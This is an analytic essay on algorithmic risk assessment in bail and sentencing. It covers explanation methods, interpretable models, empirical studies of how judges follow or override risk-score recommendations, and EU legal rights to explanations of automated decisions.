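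The invented tool shows how two methods can disagree without either being mistaken. LIME gives 19 points to age and 9 to an arrest, while Shapley values give more to the defendant's three arrests than to his age when he is compared with all defendants. They differ because LIME measures the effect of one more arrest, and Shapley values measure the effect of having three arrests instead of the average number. Anyone who can see the formula can work out why the methods disagree, but if the formula is secret, the judge has only two conflicting reports.

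More recent work has not solved the problem of approximation. In their position paper *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2026) argue that nobody can verify an explanation of a complex model against the actual decision process. This seems slightly too strong, because an expert who can run the tool can measure how closely LIME's simple formula matches the tool's outputs for people like the defendant, and a court could require that figure. But a close match shows only that the formula predicts the outputs. The model may produce them in a quite different way.

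The same is true of formulas that predict what judges do. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) used court data to study magistrate judges and found that small, interpretable formulas could generally capture their decisions, although the judges sometimes differed substantially from one another. Such a formula could help a court find inconsistent decisions. But it is no substitute for the reasons a judge gives a defendant, because it describes a pattern across many cases and does not justify the decision in that defendant's case.

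A developer can also exploit post-hoc methods to hide a biased rule. LIME tests a model on artificial people made by randomly changing a real person's entries, which often produces combinations that rarely occur, such as a 19-year-old with 30 prior arrests. A developer could write software that recognizes such combinations and scores them by arrests and age alone, but gives real defendants from one postcode a higher score. The explanation would then list arrests and age, even for a man whose postcode had determined his score. An expert could expose this by changing only the postcode in real defendants' records, but would need permission to run the tool.

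Vendors can also mislead a court by less extreme means. Kolářová and Schmude point out that these explanations usually show only part of a model's logic, which leaves room for cherry-picking.

### The case for a glass box

Garrett and Rudin conclude that criminal courts should not rely on post-hoc explanations. They want "glass box" tools, their name for interpretable models, and would require the government to justify using anything else in a criminal case.

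Their case depends on the claim that courts would lose little or no accuracy. They distinguish tabular data, such as ages and numbers of convictions, from raw data, such as images, sound and long texts. Neural networks currently work best on raw data. On tabular data, which risk scores use, most modern methods are about equally accurate, including some that produce very simple models. In the studies they cite, simple models predicted new arrests as well as complex ones, and a set of interpretable models did better than both COMPAS and the PSA.

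They also offer a theory of why this happens. Whether someone is arrested in the next two years depends partly on chance events that no record contains. When chance plays a large role, many different models predict about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. Modern computers can search for the simple one, so a scale with a handful of points may result from a very large calculation.

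One weakness in the evidence is that Rudin co-wrote most of the criminal justice studies that the article relies on. Dressel and Farid provide independent support, since they matched the accuracy of COMPAS with only two facts and found that more sophisticated methods did not improve on it. Garrett and Rudin go further and say that black boxes probably perform "far more poorly" in criminal justice. Their main reason is that errors are harder to find in a black box, which is plausible, but this is an argument about how people use these tools, not a measured difference in accuracy.

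Their opponents have even less evidence. The article quotes computer scientists, lawyers and journalists who say that making a system explainable can reduce its accuracy, but these are mostly general statements, and none compares two risk assessment tools. The counter-evidence is stronger for raw data. Garrett and Rudin describe a 2019 study in which an interpretable neural network identified birds as accurately as opaque ones and showed which parts of each picture it used. Identifying birds is very different from interpreting a police report or a recorded interview, and a future bail tool that used such material might well lose accuracy if it had to be simple.

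Their claim seems well supported for today's risk scores, and it fits Buijsman's observation that there is no clear trade-off. A vendor that wants a court to accept a secret or very complex score should at least have to show that the score predicts better than a points scale on the same cases.

Garrett and Rudin acknowledge that a judge using a glass box model can see how much each factor counts but may still not understand how researchers derived the points or how accurate the scale is.

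### A true explanation with nothing to challenge

If the 23-year-old's lawyer receives the whole formula and all the entries are correct, she has a perfectly faithful explanation of the score but may still be unable to show that the recommendation is wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues give a formal account of this problem. The tool's actual recommendation depends on the probability it *estimates* from the *recorded* facts:

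recommend supervision if estimated probability (recorded facts) > 45%

The recommendation is *epistemically correct* if it is the same as the one that would follow from the real probability for people with his true facts:

recommend supervision if real probability (true facts) > 45%

The decision is *normatively correct* if it matches what actually happens, which in this example means that supervision goes to those who would be arrested again. A person can contest the decision on either ground. In practice the second is rarely available, because nobody at a bail hearing can know who would be arrested again.

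The researchers then ask what someone can learn from LIME, counterfactuals and Anchors when they also rely on common sense, such as the intuition that more prior arrests should never lower a risk score. They assume the best case, in which the intuition is correct. A conflict between the explanation and the intuition then proves that the model makes an error "somewhere" near the person being scored, but not that it is wrong about him.

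In one of their constructed examples, the real probability rises steadily with some feature, but the model's estimate falls in the upper half of the feature's range. For a person at 0.6 on that feature, the real probability is 60% and the estimate is 80%. A LIME explanation correctly shows that the estimate goes down as the feature goes up, so the model is clearly faulty. But both figures are above the 50% cut-off, so the decision about this person is correct, as are the decisions about everyone with a similar value.

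The researchers have not tested every method, but they expect the same result from others, including newer techniques that examine a model's internal workings. They conclude that people need different evidence, and they identify three kinds that can justify reversing a decision: wrong entries, relevant facts that the tool left out, and *predictive multiplicity*, where equally good models disagree about the person.

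Suppose the developers could just as well have chosen this formula:

log-odds = −2 + 0.5 × prior arrests + 0.2 if under 25

The 23-year-old would then score −0.3, or about 43%, and would not be recommended for supervision. If the two formulas predict equally well overall, there is no more reason to trust one than the other in his case.

With more models, one can calculate a minimum chance of error. Suppose the developers train 100 equally good models, and 60 recommend supervision for this man while 40 do not. If supervision is epistemically correct, 40 of the models are wrong about him, and if it isn't, 60 are wrong. One of these models picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about him. The calculation assumes that his entries are correct and that the developers had no good reason to prefer the model they used.

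A judge could use that figure as a sign that the recommendation is weak evidence, though not as proof that the man should go free, and a lawyer could make this point without arguing about how the model works. The figure also complicates the argument of Garrett and Rudin, who welcome having many equally accurate models because one of them is likely to be simple. Another simple model may treat this defendant differently, so being able to read the points scale does not make the choice of that scale any less arbitrary for him.

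Training a set of models costs money, and all of them would have to meet the same standards of fairness. Freiesleben and colleagues recognize these burdens but reply that if an organization cannot give people what they need to contest a decision, it may be questionable whether it should automate the decision at all.

Their conclusion about explanations covers only whether a decision is correct by the decision-maker's own standards. They deliberately leave out ethical objections. In court, a lawyer can also argue that a fact should not count even if it predicts well, and a faithful explanation helps her do so. If it shows that a man's postcode raised his score, she has a legal objection without having to prove that the estimate is wrong.

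They also assume that the decision-maker wants to correct mistakes and will respond to good evidence. They admit that many settings are adversarial and leave open who would then supply the evidence and who would mediate. In a criminal case the judge can mediate, but the defense may still depend on a vendor for the evidence. Metikos (2024), in *Explaining and Contesting Judicial Profiling Systems*, is more hopeful that a right to an explanation could help litigants, though he warns that technical opacity and private rights can hinder it.

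### Records of the whole process

None of these methods would explain why the county chose 45%. If the cut-off were 55%, the 23-year-old would have no recommendation against him. Somebody decided how many people the county was willing to supervise unnecessarily to prevent a certain number of new arrests. Freiesleben and colleagues call setting such a cut-off an ethical decision, and Kolářová and Schmude think people need the reasons for such choices as well as an explanation of the model.

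*Reviewability* aims to preserve such choices by identifying the records an organization must keep so that others can later review both the individual decision and the process behind it. As Brandes (2026) explains in *Record Sufficiency*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh developed the idea by dividing an automated decision process into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation, and working out which records are appropriate at each stage. The records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible.

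For the invented tool, the commissioning records would show why the county bought it and who set the cut-off. The model-building records would cover the training data and any formulas the developers rejected. For the hearing, the court would keep the man's entries, the version of the tool, the result and what the judge did with it. The investigation records would cover complaints and later checks. A reviewer could then find faults that an explanation of one score would miss, such as the lack of a stated reason for choosing 45%. Reviewability also works for complex models because nobody has to explain their internal calculations.

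Cobbe, Lee and Singh left the format of the records to future guidance, and Brandes proposes one for individual decisions. A reader who has only the record and the items it cites should be able to explain the decision, see its limits, reconstruct it or learn why that is impossible, and challenge it. The record must also be true and give the grounds the decision-maker actually relied on. Brandes wants the decision-maker to write it when issuing the decision, because readers cannot distinguish a later account from a rationalization. Judge Horne's assurance about COMPAS does not meet that standard, because he gave it nearly seventeen months after the decision.

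Keeping records does not ensure that they contain anything useful. Brandes tested an automatic format check on 164 deliberately defective versions of three invented records. The check caught every version with a required field missing and none of the others, and it accepted a record in which the main fields were present but empty. He also examined 25 real statements by online platforms explaining why they had restricted content or accounts, as EU law requires. In 18 of them, the platform did not explain in the free text why the item broke the rule. The sample is small, and Brandes checked coding done by a language model rather than coding the statements himself. But courts that give judges a form to fill in could easily get similar results.

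People can also keep dishonest records. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which most of those who noticed a change from this kind of record-keeping described it as positive, but some reported that colleagues had adjusted the timing or content of records or falsified them. No automatic check can detect a well-formed false record. A court can reduce the risk by having the software log the entries, the version and when the judge opened the result, and by having someone outside the court keep the log.

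## How judges follow and override recommendations in practice

Supporters of wider access to data and explanations hope that judges would use them to decide better when to follow a tool and when to override it. Whether that hope is realistic depends partly on how judges now respond to recommendations.

Some critics say that judges follow recommendations too readily because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Others say that judges override too often and on poor grounds. Both can be true of the same judge, who might reject half of a tool's recommendations and still accept most of the wrong ones. But a court worried about automation bias would want to make overriding easier, while a court worried about bad overrides would want to make it harder.

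### Agreement is not deference

In *AI Evidence and Due Process*, MacKenzie (2026), a retired American judge, writes that when an algorithm and a human assess a case together, the algorithm shapes the outcome in the substantial majority of cases. He calls this "delegation without accountability". To measure deference, researchers need to know what a judge would have decided without the algorithm. A high rate of agreement would not prove MacKenzie right, because judges often reach the same result as the algorithm on their own.

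An experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, allows that comparison. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, describes it as the first randomized field trial of how such scores affect judicial decisions. At a first hearing, the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant without a deposit. In randomly selected cases, the judge received the defendant's PSA scores and the county's recommendation. In the other cases, the researchers knew the recommendation but the judge did not.

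*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 1,891 cases from the trial. The table uses the counts from an earlier version of the paper (2024).

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision differed from the recommendation | 284 (30%) | 232 (24%) |
| Cash bail, though the tool recommended a signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
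| Signature bond, though the tool recommended cash bail | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| Cash bail in total | 238 (25%) | 243 (26%) |

The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of the cases where the judge had not seen it and 76% of the cases where the judge had. Showing the recommendation therefore increased agreement by about six percentage points, so the 76% figure alone overstates how often the judge deferred to the tool. Even after seeing the recommendation, the judge chose a signature bond in almost half of the cases where the tool favored cash bail.

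The decisions did not become measurably more accurate. The researchers counted two kinds of mistake: cash bail for a person who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, and a signature bond for a person who did not. Only the second kind is visible, because nobody knows what the people given cash bail would otherwise have done. Random assignment gets around this problem as long as the aim is only to compare the two groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the same unknown number, *N*, would be arrested again if everyone received a signature bond. Then:

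unnecessary cash bail = people given cash bail − (*N* − people arrested after a signature bond)

Suppose that, without the score, the judge sets cash bail for 250 people, and the police arrest 150 of the others. In a second group, with the score, the judge sets cash bail for 240 people, and the police again arrest 150 of the others. If *N* people in each group would be arrested without cash bail, the first group has 400 − *N* unnecessary cash bails and the second has 390 − *N*. *N* is unknown, but the difference is 10 whatever its value.

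In the real data, the differences were small enough to be due to chance, both overall and separately for men, women, white defendants and non-white defendants. The judge's overrides did not become noticeably more accurate. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, though it found hints that the score made the judge more lenient toward women and stricter toward high-risk men.

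These are interim results from one county, covering about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method. The trial varied only whether the judge saw the score and recommendation, so it cannot show how the same judge would have decided with more information about how the tool worked or how well it performed locally.

### Recommendations without new information

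Recommendations influenced judges more strongly in Kentucky, although they gave the judges no new information about a defendant's risk. Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), a newsletter item about the research, explains that before June 2011 the state's bail judges saw risk scores but no recommendations. From that month they also received recommendations, but only for defendants who scored below a cut-off.

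Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score. Defendants just above and just below the cut-off pose nearly the same risk, and judges saw scores for both groups before and after June 2011. If decisions change only for defendants below the cut-off, the recommendation is the likely cause. Albright found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. If 50 of 100 borderline defendants would have received lenient terms without the recommendation, 65 to 70 would receive them with it. McKay (2025), discussing the study in *Who decides?*, emphasizes that the predictions themselves had not changed.

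One explanation, which Albright suggests, is that judges take less of the blame for a mistake if they were following a recommendation. A judge who releases a man who then commits a robbery can point out that the state's own tool recommended leniency. Without the recommendation, the risk of a robbery would have been the same, but she would have taken more of the blame.

If this is right, the Kentucky judges may have checked and understood the scores, but followed the recommendation because it protected them. Better data or a better explanation would not remove that motive. The study also concerns borderline cases, and we cannot tell from an increase in lenient decisions whether those decisions were good.

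In a separate study of the same reform, Megan Stevenson found that it significantly changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased releases. The changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Her results are compatible with Albright's, because more lenient terms in borderline cases do not necessarily free many more people, and some defendants would have paid the bail anyway. But the reform also changed other parts of bail law, so comparing the years before and after it cannot isolate the tool's effect.

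Elections can also affect how closely judges follow a tool. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to their usual behavior shortly afterwards, so the change presumably did not come from learning more about the tool. There was little change in how often released defendants missed court or were arrested, so the extra agreement did not make the decisions noticeably better.

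### Declining influence in Virginia

Virginia introduced a risk assessment for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied what judges did with its recommendations in a paper whose 2024 version Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize. Judges often overrode the recommendations. The tool's influence also declined over time, whereas one would expect it to grow if judges were becoming dependent on the tool.

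The study estimated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations to divert people from prison. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The estimate assumes that the people who were imprisoned would have reoffended as often as released people with the same scores. If judges imprisoned some of them because of real dangers that the score missed, reoffending would have risen by more than the study estimated.

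A defendant's age, marital status and employment helped predict when judges would depart from the tool, and these departures tended to be lenient. Race also predicted departures, with black defendants receiving longer sentences. The lenient departures are hard to call mistakes, because sentencing has several legitimate purposes and a risk score addresses only one. A judge may be lenient with a 20-year-old because she considers him less culpable, even though she accepts that he is likely to reoffend. The racial pattern is more troubling, since it suggests that overrides can bring back a bias the tool was supposed to reduce.

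Other studies have not found a large effect either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending after courts adopted risk tools, but more than half the studies had a serious risk of bias. They conclude that judges have not relied too much on these tools, and that this should reduce fears of automation bias.

That conclusion seems right about how often judges follow recommendations, but it is too reassuring about automation bias. The danger is that judges will accept wrong outputs, and none of these studies isolated cases with wrong scores to see whether judges noticed. The Dane County judge could have rejected dozens of sound recommendations and still missed every data-entry mistake. The Kentucky evidence also shows that a recommendation can substantially affect close cases, an effect that an average over all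 cases may hide.

### Most judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it

The main evidence for the second complaint comes from Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023). *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States who used a locally developed tool between 2016 and early 2020. The judges were unusually well informed. Their report for each defendant contained a recommendation, separate scores from 1 to 6 for missing court and for a new arrest, and every fact the tool had used. It also included facts the tool ignored, such as the defendant's address and a detailed description of the charges. The judges had all been trained in the scoring system and could calculate a more detailed score themselves.

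The judges still often disagreed with the tool. They overrode 12% of its recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of its recommendations to detain high-risk ones, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. As in Dane County, they overrode harsh recommendations much more often than lenient ones.

To find out whether these overrides helped, the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of those 80 (20%) miss court or are arrested. The tool would have released the 80 defendants with the lowest scores. If 14 of them (17.5%) would have missed court or been arrested, the judge's discretion raised the rate by 2.5 percentage points. A judge who is more lenient than the tool's designers still does as well as the tool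 in this comparison if she releases the defendants with the lowest scores.

Comparing the judges with the tool is difficult because the tool would have released some people whom the judges detained, and nobody observed what those people would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released far more people than others. The outcomes in the lenient judges' cases therefore indicate how the stricter judges' detainees would have behaved, and the researchers extrapolated from them. The result depends heavily on this extrapolation, without which the data would have been compatible with anything from none to 98% of the judges doing worse than the tool.

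Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it. On average, their discretion raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done no worse by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining 10% did better than the tool in both accuracy and fairness. The abstract of the journal version reports the same findings.

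This is stronger evidence of bad overrides than the Virginia study because the law allowed these judges to consider only the risk of missed hearings and new arrests. They could not justify an override by another purpose, such as punishment. Some judges may have cared more about violent crime than about missed hearings, but the researchers got similar results when they looked at each outcome separately. However, arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, and the study covers only one city.

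### Why a tool can beat judges in one place and not another

Evidence from Dane County seems to contradict this result. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that simply applying the PSA's recommendations would have been less accurate than the judge's own decisions, mainly because it would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail. The judge's decisions were clearly preferable if an unnecessary cash bail was considered at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new arrest. Below that weight the comparison was inconclusive, and the tool did not outperform the judge at any weight the researchers tried.

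The two studies measure different things, though. In Dane County, the researchers tested the actual recommendations, including the county's decision about when to recommend cash bail. In the mid-Atlantic city, they adjusted the tool's cut-off to each judge's release rate and tested only how well it ranked people. A tool can rank people well by risk while its local table recommends cash bail for far too many of them. A judge is then right to depart from many recommendations, but would do better to release the people with the lowest scores first. This distinction probably explains part of the difference between the studies' results, although the tools and the local populations also differed.

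A judge could state in her reasons whether she disagrees with the county's threshold or with the defendant's score. If she thinks the threshold is too low, she can say so without disputing the score, and the parties can argue about the threshold. But she needs a reason specific to the defendant if she thinks the score ranks him too high.

### What the better judges did differently

The best and worst judges in the mid-Atlantic city used the information in the score very similarly, overriding the tool about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar in the data. The two groups also had similar demographics, political affiliations and years of experience, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

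The better and weaker judges differed in how they handled facts that the tool did not use. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which did not predict missed hearings or arrests particularly well, and too little to aggravating factors that the pretrial officer had noted. In a survey, they attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges emphasized mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The weaker judges were also more easily swayed by events in other cases. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offense while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable improvement in outcomes.

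Angelova and colleagues tested this further with a model that predicted each group's decisions from the information available to the tool. The model reproduces the judges' general habits but leaves out whatever is special about a case. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so their attention to special circumstances improved those decisions. The weaker judges did worse than their model, which suggests that their case-by-case adjustments mostly added noise.

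Using facts missing from the score therefore helps some judges override it well and leads others into error. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the sample contained only 62 judges, so the top 10% were about six people and any description of them is tentative.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, which found that judges working without a tool released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a predicted risk of 48%. The judges tended to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous if the charge was serious. A judge who does the same when overriding a tool will make most of her mistakes in the cases where the charge is most striking.

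### When only departures need reasons

One response to bad overrides is to make judges explain them. Kentucky's bail rule required judges to give a reason when they departed from the recommendation, but not when they followed it. Some Chinese courts create a similar asymmetry by warning judges who deviate from the results in similar cases.

Both practices allow a judge to disagree, but they make it easier to follow the recommendation, whether or not it is right. Departing from it can take a busy judge longer, and she may have to defend her decision later, whereas nobody will ask her about a decision that matched the recommendation. Since Kentucky's recommendations came with this rule, Albright's estimate may reflect the extra work and scrutiny that come with departing, as well as the influence of the recommendation itself.

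The best argument for such rules is consistency. Two defendants with the same record should not be treated differently because they came before different judges, and the mid-Atlantic results suggest that most judges' overrides do little except create such differences. Discouraging overrides would then improve decisions on average, even if it prevented some good overrides. A court that collected judges' reasons for overriding might also discover that one of them keeps detaining people because of out-of-state addresses, and could tell her that this is a poor predictor.

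But the rule puts the same burden on judges whose overrides are better than the tool's recommendations. It also does nothing about wrong scores that judges accept, because the court has no record of why they agreed. A court that reviewed only the written reasons would get a distorted picture of the tool, because it would miss the cases in which judges should have doubted the output but didn't.

When a system warns judges that a decision departs from similar cases, whoever decides which facts make two cases similar also influences the result. Yet a judge who conforms never has to say whether the cases really were alike, and her decision then becomes one of the similar cases for the next judge. After a few years, the pattern may look like the settled view of many judges when most of them were just avoiding a warning.

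The effect of requiring judges to explain overrides also depends on what the tool recommends. In Kentucky, the recommendations favored leniency, so judges had to give a reason when they were harsher than the tool advised. The people with the most to complain about therefore received an explanation. If a tool recommended detention, the same rule would require judges to give a reason for releasing someone but not for jailing them.

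A better rule would require judges to give reasons for every decision to detain someone or set cash bail, whatever the tool recommended. In Dane County, judges would have had to write reasons in about a quarter of the cases. A court could add a sentence or two when it releases someone against a recommendation to detain, since the prosecution and any victim have an interest in those decisions. Judges would then have less to gain from agreeing with the tool, although agreeing would still protect them from some of the blame if the decision turned out badly.

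### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

Most research on explanations has studied people other than judges. In experiments on predicting reoffending, lay participants have been fairly resistant to algorithmic advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing the advice. In another, by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, participants with algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than those without it, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm alone.

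The same pattern appears in other fields. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a meta-analysis of experiments, found that, on average, people with AI assistance did better than people alone but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. In many of the experiments, participants saw an explanation or a confidence level along with the AI's suggested answer, but neither made a significant difference to how well the person and the AI performed together.

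Explanations can affect people even when their average effect is zero. An explanation might persuade people to accept more of the correct answers and also more of the wrong ones, and the two effects could cancel out. The second effect would be much more worrying for a court, because a fluent explanation of a wrong score could make a judge less likely to check the file. To detect it, researchers have to report separately what people do when the system is right and when it is wrong, because an overall accuracy figure hides the difference, just as it hid the wrong flags in the earlier example of two counties.

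The closest thing to a field test of how people respond to wrong scores is a study of a child-welfare hotline by Chouldechova (2022) and her co-authors. Call workers used a risk score to help decide which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. A technical fault sometimes made the system display a score that was too high or too low. The workers' decisions generally moved closer to the tool's assessments after it was introduced, but workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong. They did not know about the fault, so they must have noticed that something about the case did not fit the score.

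The study suggests that professionals can catch some wrong scores if they have independent information about the case, which is encouraging for supporters of access. A judge who sees the entries and the underlying record is in a similar position. But the workers did not need an explanation of how the model worked, so the study supports access to case inputs more than access to explanations. It also concerned errors in the displayed score, and a hotline worker or judge would find it much harder to notice that a tool gives slightly too much weight to youth in every case.

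Feedback may be more useful than either. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues that people are better at judging an AI system's accuracy, and their own, if they learn the correct answer after each case. Research on predicting crime gives some support to this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi attribute the good results of lay participants in a study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid partly to immediate feedback. Participants in later studies without feedback were considerably less accurate.

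Judges receive very little feedback of this kind. If a judge detains someone, she never finds out whether he would have come back to court. If she releases him and he comes back, another judge may handle the hearing, and nobody has a reason to tell her that the release went well. The failures she hears about are likely to be the serious ones, which is how the weaker judges in the mid-Atlantic city came to overreact. A court could send each judge a regular summary of what happened to the people she released against a recommendation, with local figures for similar defendants. The summary could not show what the people she detained would have done if released, so she would learn more about her overrides toward release than about those toward detention.

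### The missing test with judges

The evidence only partly supports the belief that better-informed judges override better. The mid-Atlantic judges could see every entry and had learned how the scoring worked, yet 90% of them did worse than the tool when they overrode it. The study had no group of less-informed judges for comparison, so they might have done even worse with only the score. The hotline study suggests that information about the case helps people notice some wrong scores. In Kentucky and before elections, judges seem to have changed their behavior because their incentives changed, and more information would not prevent that.

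None of the field studies randomly assigned which judges saw the case inputs, local validation figures or an explanation. The Dane County trial could have been extended to do this. One group of judges would see only the score, and three other groups would also see either the inputs and the records behind them, local reoffending rates, or an explanation of the score. Comparing the groups would show which kind of information improved decisions, and whether any of it made judges more confident without improving their decisions.

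To measure whether judges catch wrong scores, researchers would need cases where they knew the score was wrong. No court could plant errors in the files of real defendants, but judges could decide mock cases based on old files, some with a conviction removed or another person's arrest added. The researchers could then count how many errors each group of judges found, how many correct scores they rejected, and whether their written reasons would have let a lawyer challenge the result. Judges in mock cases would not risk being blamed for their decisions, which seems to have mattered in Kentucky, so a court would still need a field trial before concluding that its judges would behave the same way with real defendants.

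## Legal rights to the data and to an explanation

A party might have a legal right to better information even if it did little to improve judges' overrides. What the party can demand depends on the country, whether the case is civil or criminal, and who holds the material. EU law contains several written rights to information about automated decisions, but some do not cover judges and others do not apply yet. American defendants have no general federal right of this kind and rely mainly on due process and the rules about what one side must disclose to the other.

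### The word "solely" in the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people obtain a copy of the data an organization holds about them. If the organization uses the data for an automated decision, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". This right is linked to Article 22, which says people need not accept a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has consented to, or that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards.

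When a judge reads a score before deciding, the decision does not appear to be solely automated. But in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the business that receives the score draws strongly on it. A litigant could argue that the same applies when a judge simply adopts a score. He would have to show how heavily the judge relied on it, which is difficult unless she says so in her reasons.

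Criminal defendants face a bigger obstacle because the GDPR does not apply when courts and other authorities process data to prosecute crimes or enforce sentences. A European defendant could not normally use it to find out how software calculated his bail score. A separate 2016 directive covers this processing and lets people see the data about them, with exceptions, but it has no equivalent of the GDPR's Article 15(1)(h). The GDPR matters more in civil and administrative cases, and as a guide to what European judges think an explanation should contain.

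### A refused phone contract

The leading authority on that question is the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment of February 27, 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her finances as inadequate. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment. The company had told CK that it gave "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her, and had given her a score that indicated high creditworthiness, which did not explain the refusal. It replied to the order that the rest was a trade secret.

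An Austrian court ruled against the company in October 2019, but CK had to sue again to enforce the ruling. The Vienna court then appointed an expert to work out what information the company had to give her. The expert said this included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different facts earned the same value. The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check whether the company's account was true.

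The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, in a concise form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, and the system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), she must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how.

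The words "actually applied" are probably the most useful part of the ruling for litigants. They exclude a plausible account that does not match the calculation, and a strict court might use them to reject some post-hoc explanations of complex models. The suggestion about changed data is weaker because the company can choose which change to mention, just as the vendor of the invented bail tool could cite either the 23-year-old's arrests or his age.

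The ruling also helps ordinary readers more than experts. Most people would learn little from a formula, but an expert needs one to check a score properly, and the Court did not require companies to disclose the full algorithm. The right to check one's own data is more secure because the Court of Justice of the European Union based it on the general right of access in Article 15(1), which applies whether or not a decision is automated. The GDPR therefore protects access to case inputs fairly well, but gives a litigant no comparable right to the training data, the reference group or the validation data.

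If a company like Dun & Bradstreet believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much someone like CK may see. Austrian law had generally ruled out access where it would compromise a business secret, but the Court held that a country cannot fix the outcome in advance.

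Under such a procedure, somebody in the *Loomis* case would at least have seen the weights. But if only the judge sees them, she knows something about the defendant that he has no opportunity to answer, which was the problem in *Gardner*. An EU directive on trade secrets has a better model, written for lawsuits about stolen secrets. The judge may restrict access to documents and hearings to a few people, but these must include at least one person from each side and the parties' lawyers.

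Enforcing these rights can also take too long to help a person in jail before trial, who needs an answer within days. In CK's case, more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favor and the judgment in Luxembourg, which then left the Vienna court to finish the case.

### Court tools as high-risk AI

The EU's 2024 AI Act can apply even when a decision is not fully automated. It imposes duties on systems that it classifies as high-risk, and Annex III lists the uses that qualify. In the unofficial copy on the website Springlex, point 8(a) covers systems meant to help judges study and interpret the facts and the law, and apply that law to the case. The European Commission gives the example of a system that analyzes the facts of a case and drafts the judgment. The Commission also considers it enough for a system to help with either interpretation or application, although the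 text joins the two with "and". On that reading, a tool that only interprets evidence for a judge would qualify.

A court cannot keep an AI system out of the high-risk category by leaving a judge in charge. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect the classification. The Act requires such involvement for systems that are already high-risk.

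Some tools may still not count as high-risk. Another law firm, Cuatrecasas, notes that the draft guidelines exclude systems used by lawyers, because lawyers do not act on behalf of a court. The same research tool could therefore be high-risk when a judge uses it but not when a lawyer does. The Act's preamble also excludes purely administrative work, such as removing names from judgments. Article 6(3) exempts certain narrow or preparatory tasks that pose no significant risk, and the maker of a program that sorts case files might rely on it. *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, a summary by the consultancy Management Solutions, says this exemption does not cover profiling. A risk score profiles a person, so the exemption could not apply to it.

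Two other cases are less clear. The Act covers only systems that infer how to produce their outputs, so a short points scale such as the PSA might not count as AI at all. The classification also depends on the maker's intended use, so it is uncertain how the Act treats a judge who uses a general chatbot on her own initiative. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cannot settle such questions, since they state that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

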